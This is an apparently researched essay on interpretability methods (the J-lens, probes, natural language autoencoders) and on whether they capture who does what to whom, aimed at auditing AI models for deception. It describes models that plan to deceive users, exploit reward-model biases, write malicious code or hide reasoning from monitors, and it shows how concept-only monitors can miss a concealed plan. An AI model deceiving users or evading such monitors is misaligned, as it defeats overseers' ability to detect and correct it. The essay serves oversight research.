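The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to answer "doctor" than "lawyer". It is positive whenever the doctor gave the treatment, so the model got all four right. The main experiment used 2,400 sentences per model, covering three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger.

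The researchers split the vector at the end of each sentence into its J-space component (made from 16 J-lens vectors) and the remainder, then trained linear probes to read the role from each part. For comparison, they also projected the vector onto 16 random directions.

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Vector without the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
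| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. On average, 16 random directions capture only 0.3% of the squared length of a vector with 5,120 numbers, yet they revealed slightly more about roles than the J-space component did. The J-space component didn't come out ahead with quadratic probes either, even though these could read a multiplicative code. The role information is clearly present in the model at the end of the sentence, but hardly any of it is in the J-space.

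However, the researchers read these vectors before the model had seen the question. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space depends on what the model has to do. When they asked about a passage's grammatical tense before showing it, "past" appeared among the J-lens words. It didn't appear when they asked for the next word, even though the model used the right tense. Roles might also enter the J-space once a question calls for them. The words that Dawlah and colleagues found in the J-space included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", as if the models were treating the examples as grammar exercises. Putting the question first would be a fairer test of what the J-space can hold.

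**Steering.** Dawlah and colleagues next looked for a direction that changes which person the model treats as the actor. For each name, they averaged the directions that most increased that name's score relative to the other's when the model answered the role question. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing the activation one way raised the score by 0.94, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 0.99. A random push of the same size had almost no effect.

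A push can make the model output "doctor" more often without changing its representation of who acted. In the example above, the average score is 8.56 when the doctor acts and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a gap of 10.25. If a push adds 1 to all four scores, the model becomes more likely to output "doctor", but the gap stays the same. A push that changed the model's representation of who acted should narrow the gap.

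The gap didn't narrow in any model. With the strongest push in Gemma-3-27B-IT, it widened by 0.18, compared with 0.22 when the researchers pushed along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef. This isn't very surprising, because they averaged over sentences in which the person acted and sentences in which the person didn't, so the direction probably means something close to "answer *doctor*", much like a J-lens vector. They also subtracted the average activation for one role from the average for the other, but at the end of the sentence the resulting direction was unstable and had no visible effect on the answers.

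The editing method also failed a basic check. Swapping the J-lens components of two names, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should change which one the model says. In every model, the swap changed the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point, when passing required at least five. The edit covered only one layer, which may have been too little. The steering result is therefore weak evidence that the J-space has no influence on roles.

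**Ablation.** In the last experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the vector at a person's name. They then measured how much of its margin the model lost on the role question and on a question about which person matched a professional cue. The last two columns show the share lost on the role question minus the share lost on the professional-cue question.

| Model | Accuracy on roles | Extra loss on roles | Extra loss with random directions |
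|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% → 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% → 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% → 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model. Removing them at the names caused clear damage specific to roles only in Gemma-3-27B-IT. The result held with two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, which is meant to be more accurate in early layers. Dawlah and colleagues note that the cause could be this model's size or its instruction training. Size alone is unlikely to explain it, because Qwen3.6-27B is about as large and showed no such damage.

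They count Gemma-3-12B as showing no role-specific damage, but "unclear" would be better. Its extra loss was nearly as large as the bigger Gemma model's. They discounted that loss because the model also did worse on the comparison question and the two questions weren't equally hard for it to begin with.

It's also unclear what the ablation removed from Gemma-3-27B-IT. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", and information moves only forwards, so the vector at "doctor" must be the same in both and can't contain the doctor's role, which depends on later words. Removing J-lens directions there may have damaged something the model uses later, such as a tag for looking up the doctor. Measuring the damage separately for people mentioned first and second would help show whether the J-space holds roles or only information that the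 model uses to assign them.

**New pairs of people.** The accuracies near 98% come from probes that had seen the same pairs of people in training. On a pair they hadn't seen, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28% with the whole vector and 32% with the J-space component. Both are worse than guessing, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to how they set up the probes. The probes may have learned something specific to each pair, such as "the doctor acts on the nurse", instead of a general representation of who acts.

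Probes transferred somewhat better at the names. On new pairs, they scored 59% to 64% on the whole vector, 58% to 71% on random directions, and 51% to 52% on the J-space component. If every type of sentence leaves the first person's role open at that person's name, even a perfect probe would have to guess on half the sentences and could score only about 75%. The whole vector's scores would then be better than they look. But Qwen3.6-27B's probes scored 71% on random directions and only 59% on the whole vector. Random directions can't contain more information than the vector they come from, so this gap suggests that the probes were also poor at finding a general rule.

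The decoding results are the most convincing part of the study. They show that a trained probe could recover the roles in these sentences, but that the roles were largely absent from the J-space at the point the researchers examined.

### Readouts that write sentences

A readout that produces sentences could specify who does what to whom, as in "the model plans to deceive the user". Gurnee and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it, and another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

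Gurnee and colleagues say that these methods can express relationships the J-lens can't, but require much more computation and may describe things that aren't in the activation. Errors of this kind seem especially likely with roles, because a sentence about deceiving normally names a deceiver and a target. A readout that has detected only "model", "user" and "deceive" may therefore assign the roles by plausibility. Rebuilding the activation from the description offers limited protection, because a description with the roles reversed could still rebuild most of the vector if the pairing accounts for only a small part of it.

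Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing natural language autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT but didn't do so. Their sentences would suit such a test, because a faithful description should reverse the roles whenever the sentence does. Including unlikely sentences, such as one in which a patient treats a doctor, would help because guessing from general knowledge would give the wrong answer. Researchers could also average the activations from two sentences with opposite roles and ask for a description of the result. The average gives no basis for choosing either assignment, so if the readout confidently names one person as the actor, the role is probably made up.

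## What an audit of a model's beliefs has to show about entities

An audit of an AI model looks for problems that the model's ordinary answers might hide, such as a plan to deceive the user. Many claims an auditor wants to check are relational, such as "The model is hiding a failed test from the user," which has a deceiver and a target. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine models that interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire, perhaps relying on race or gender while giving other reasons. To catch this, an auditor would need to know which applicant the model associates with which trait.

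When a model writes out its reasoning, the grammar shows who does what to whom. A model that writes "I'll tell the user the tests passed" when they failed has named the deceiver and the target. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

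凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. Auditors will then have to rely more on activations, which lack the grammar that shows which attribute belongs to which entity in a written sentence.

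### A worked case

In a hypothetical audit, there are 10,000 transcripts. The model plans to deceive the user in 10 of them, the user plans to deceive the model in 490, and the rest involve no deception. A monitor that detects only the concepts "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive", and not who plans to deceive whom, flags all 500 transcripts with deception, but the model plans the deception in only 2% of them.

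Now suppose the auditor adds a reading of who is deceiving whom, and keeps only the flags where the reading names the model as the deceiver. If the reading is correct with probability *a*, the odds that a remaining flag is right are

(10/490) × *a*/(1 − *a*)

| Monitor | Transcripts flagged | Real cases among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 500 | 10 | 2% |
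| With a role reading that is 60% accurate | 202 | 6 | 3% |
| With a role reading that is 97.8% accurate | About 21 | 9.8 on average | 48% |

About half the flags from even the best of these monitors are wrong, because users who deceive models are 49 times as common here as models that deceive users. For 90% of its flags to be right, the monitor would have to identify who is deceiving whom with about 99.8% accuracy.

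The calculation assumes that the reading is equally accurate for both kinds of deception. A real probe gives a score, and the auditor can choose how high the score must be to flag a case. If a stricter threshold caught only 8 of the 10 real cases but wrongly flagged 1% of the 490 others, 62% of the flags would be right.

Both accuracies come from the role test that Dawlah and colleagues ran on Gemma-3-27B-IT. The higher is for pairs of people the probe had seen in training, and the lower is for new pairs, read at the person's name. If the monitor had the J-space component's accuracy of 57%, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

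The higher figure may not apply to a real audit, even though an auditor knows in advance that the parties are the model and the user and can train a probe on that pair. The test sentences stated outright who did what, but a model's plan may never appear as a sentence, and the user may be "Greg", "the customer" or a company. Dawlah and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to realistic monitoring.

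### Whose belief is it?

A probe can match the right property with the right entity without showing who holds the belief. Suppose a user shows a model a picture of a blue square and writes, "The square is red, isn't it?" To reply sensibly, the model has to represent what the user thinks as well as what the picture shows. A probe that outputs "the square is red" may have found the model's representation of the user's belief. An auditor who attributes that belief to the model will conclude that the model misread the picture, but the model may represent the square as blue and be about to correct the user, or to agree anyway.

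Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep track of what characters believe. Their stories had two characters, each of whom filled an opaque container. This is a shortened version:

*Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does.*

The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories that it answered correctly.

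Prakash and colleagues propose that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. It stores the numbers of the coffee's character and container at the word "coffee", much as language models store binding IDs. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model brings their numbers to the end of the text. It uses them to look back for the matching drink's number, then looks back again to retrieve the word "coffee".

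They tested the last step by patching the vector at the end of the text. The replacement vector came from a story that introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. After layer 56, patching made the model answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" isn't the right answer to either question, which is strong evidence that the vector at those layers carried "the first drink" and not yet a particular word.

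Other stories added that one character could observe the other. If Bob can see Carla's actions, the model should answer that he believes the cup contains coffee. The researchers copied activations from stories like this into stories where he couldn't see her. In layers 10 to 23, patching the sentence about who could see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, patching the question and answer had the same effect. In the layers between, the researchers had to patch both. This suggests that the model stores something at the sentence about visibility and looks it up when it processes the question. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it retrieves the number of the character Bob is watching, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

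A model therefore also has to bind each belief to the person who holds it, and it could presumably get this wrong too, for instance by attributing Carla's belief to Bob. The experiments don't show how often that happens, because they used only stories the model got right.

The main stories leave some doubt about whether the model represents beliefs as such, because a character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, and is never mistaken. Carla's number at "coffee" might mean "Carla poured this", and the model could work out what she believes from what she did. A harder test would have Carla replace Bob's beer with tea while he is away. The bottle would then contain tea, but Bob would still believe it contained beer. If the model kept track of both, an auditor who found "bottle" bound to "beer" would need to know that this was only Bob's view.

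A model's own view can be equally hard to pick out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that training a model to be an assistant gives its J-space the assistant's "point of view". The model's reactions to a message, such as a safety concern, appear there while it is still reading. When the model plays a character other than Claude, "fictional" appears among the J-lens words, which could warn an auditor not to treat the character's statements as the model's beliefs. But "fictional" also appears when the model recognises that it is being tested. In a role-played test, the word alone wouldn't show whether the model considers only its character's lines fictional or the user's whole scenario.

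### Do the criteria for belief already require binding?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They require the tag to have accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and they treat each as a matter of degree. They don't name binding in any of these four criteria, but an auditor can make each one require it by choosing the right test.

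| Requirement | Roughly what it means | A test that involves binding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right | Tag "The square is red" for a red square and blue circle, then for a blue square and red circle |
| Coherence | The tags fit together logically | Tag "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Ann" |
| Uniformity | The same kind of tag works across subjects | Tag who did what for pairs of people absent from the probe's training |
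| Use | The model's output depends on the tag | Change the tag for "The square is red" and check that answers about the circle stay the same |

An additive code fails the accuracy test because it is the same for both scenes, so any tag based on it is wrong for one of them. It could still do well on general knowledge sentences. A system can tag "New Orleans is in Louisiana" as true because those words often appear together, without representing which place is inside the other. High accuracy on such sentences is not evidence of binding.

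Coherence is a less useful test for claims about deception than for claims about height. Ann and Bob can't each be taller than the other, so a system that tags both "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Ann" as true is incoherent. But a model and a user can deceive each other, so a system can coherently tag both "The model deceives the user" and "The user deceives the model" as true. Coherence also requires the same tag for "The model deceives the user" and "The user is deceived by the model", but a list of concepts meets this requirement automatically because it ignores the roles.

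Uniformity is the hardest of the four criteria for Dawlah and colleagues' role probes to meet, as they did poorly on new pairs of people. Showing use requires more than showing that an edit changes the output, because the edit might change the answers about every entity in the same way.

The criteria require binding in principle, but a reading that doesn't capture binding can still pass a weak set of tests. It would be safer to make binding a separate requirement, with tests that keep the same concepts and change only which entity has which property or role.

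Reading truth tags also avoids part of the problem because the auditor starts with a sentence. If the auditor gives the model "The model plans to deceive the user" and reads the sentence's truth tag, the sentence already specifies who deceives whom. This works if the model binds the roles correctly as it reads. But the auditor has to think of the right sentence first, and the tag may be the model's reaction to the sentence rather than something it represented while doing the task.

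### Probes that start with the entity

Some of the best-known evidence that language models represent the world also comes from probes that start with the entity. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied the older models BART and T5 on two sets of texts. The Alchemy texts described beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts came from a text game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys.

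The probe took a proposition, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", and turned it into a vector using the same language model. It then compared this vector with the model's activations at words the researchers had chosen, which for Alchemy were the words that first described the beaker. So the probe had to decide what the second beaker contained, but not which beaker the activations were about.

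With T5, the probe got the final contents of 75.5% of beakers right, compared with 62.7% for assuming that no beaker changed. It got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time, about what we'd expect for seven beakers if its errors were independent. In TextWorld, it got every property or relation right for 96.9% of objects and object pairs, but it got the complete situation right in 53.8% of texts. An audit that depends on several facts being right together should also report how often the probe gets the complete situation right.

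Li and colleagues also tested how much it mattered which words they probed. In Alchemy, probing the words for the wrong beaker was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. In TextWorld, the researchers could decide whether the chest was open by probing the words "old key", and probing the words for a different object lowered T5's score for individual objects only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

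A property found at "old key" may not belong to the key. When the probe was given a proposition about the chest, it did nearly as well with the activations at "old key" as with those at "chest". Part of the reason may be that the game is predictable. A baseline that always gave the most common state, without using a language model, scored 81.8% on TextWorld objects over the full test set.

Their intervention is better evidence that the models stored facts about particular beakers. They began with a text that emptied the first beaker, then replaced the activations for the description of the second beaker with those from a text that emptied the second. They checked whether T5's next instruction made sense given which beakers were empty:

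| | Sensible if the first beaker is empty | Sensible if the second beaker is empty | Sensible if both are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| After the replacement | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

The edit changed how T5 treated the second beaker and mostly preserved how it treated the first, which is close to what a belief about a particular beaker requires.

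The same method wouldn't work unchanged on most current language models, because information in them moves only forwards. BART and T5 have an encoder in which information moves in both directions, so the activations at the first description of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. In a forward-only model, an auditor would have to look at the activations at later words, which may concern several beakers at once.

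Herrmann and Levinstein also mention probes for the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, then trained a separate probe for each square of the board to classify it as empty, black or white. The researchers specified the square by choosing the probe, so a result such as "black" could only be about that square.

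In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well on this model if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The direction for "mine" on a given square therefore means a black piece on one turn and a white piece on the next. An auditor who had named it "black" after looking only at black's turns would be wrong on all of white's. To interpret the probe's reading, the auditor has to know both the square and whose turn it is.

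Probes differ in how much of the pairing they leave for the model's activations to determine:

| Probe | What the researchers supply | What comes from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, beakers | The beaker, the words to examine and the possible contents | Which contents the beaker has |
| Othello | The square | Whether it is empty, mine or yours |
| Feng and colleagues, people | Lists of names and properties, and the relation for each type of property | Which names and properties are present, and which go together |

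An auditor who already knows which entity to ask about can reasonably supply it. In Othello, for example, an auditor can check all 64 squares. But a plan to deceive could involve any person or system the model has encountered, so an auditor who doesn't know the target needs something closer to the propositional probes that Feng and colleagues built. Even those probes work only for names on their list and couldn't show who was deceiving whom.

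### The case for reading concepts alone

Concept-level readings have nevertheless found real problems. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two models trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, the J-lens words included "reward" and "bias". In one that tended to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests of other behaviour, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model didn't write those words.

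None of these readings specified who was tricking whom, but that may not matter. If a user asks for ordinary code and nobody has mentioned deception, "secretly" is surprising whoever it is about, and the model is the most likely deceiver. An auditor can also read the transcript to find out who is meant. In the worked case, the concept monitor cuts the transcripts to read from 10,000 to 500 and misses none of the 10 real cases. Adding the 60% role reading would leave 202 to read but lose four of the real cases, so an auditor with time to read all 500 would do better without it. Even the 97.8% reading would have about a 20% chance of missing at least one real case, if its errors were independent.

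Consulting the transcript works best when it contains only one plausible deceiver, or when the auditor wants to know about a model's general tendencies rather than what it represented at one moment. A person can read 500 transcripts after the fact, but that is too slow for a monitor that has to block an action before it causes harm. Another AI could read the transcript faster, but it would have to work out who is deceiving whom from the same text.

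The transcript is least helpful when a model conceals its plan, which is when an auditor needs the J-lens. Suppose a user lies about their identity to get a refund, and the model silently decides to lie about the refund policy. The J-lens words might include "deceive" and "trick". An auditor who checks the transcript will see the user's lie, conclude that the words refer to it, and stop investigating.

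An auditor who relies on the transcript can also miss an honest mistake. Suppose a text states that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, but the model has bound "nurse" to Laura. A concept reading still gives "nurse", and an auditor who checks the text will conclude that the model believes Greg is a nurse. But the text only shows what the model should believe, so the auditor is assuming that the model bound the facts correctly, which is what the audit was meant to test.

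If the transcript doesn't settle the question, an auditor could change it and run the model again. In the refund example, they could remove the user's lie and keep everything else the same. If "deceive" is still among the top words, the user's lie isn't needed to explain it, and the model's own plan to deceive becomes a more likely explanation. If the word disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might have planned to lie only in response to the user's lie. The auditor would then need a reading that can distinguish the user as deceiver from the model as deceiver, or an intervention that changes what the model does to the user without changing how it treats the user's lie.
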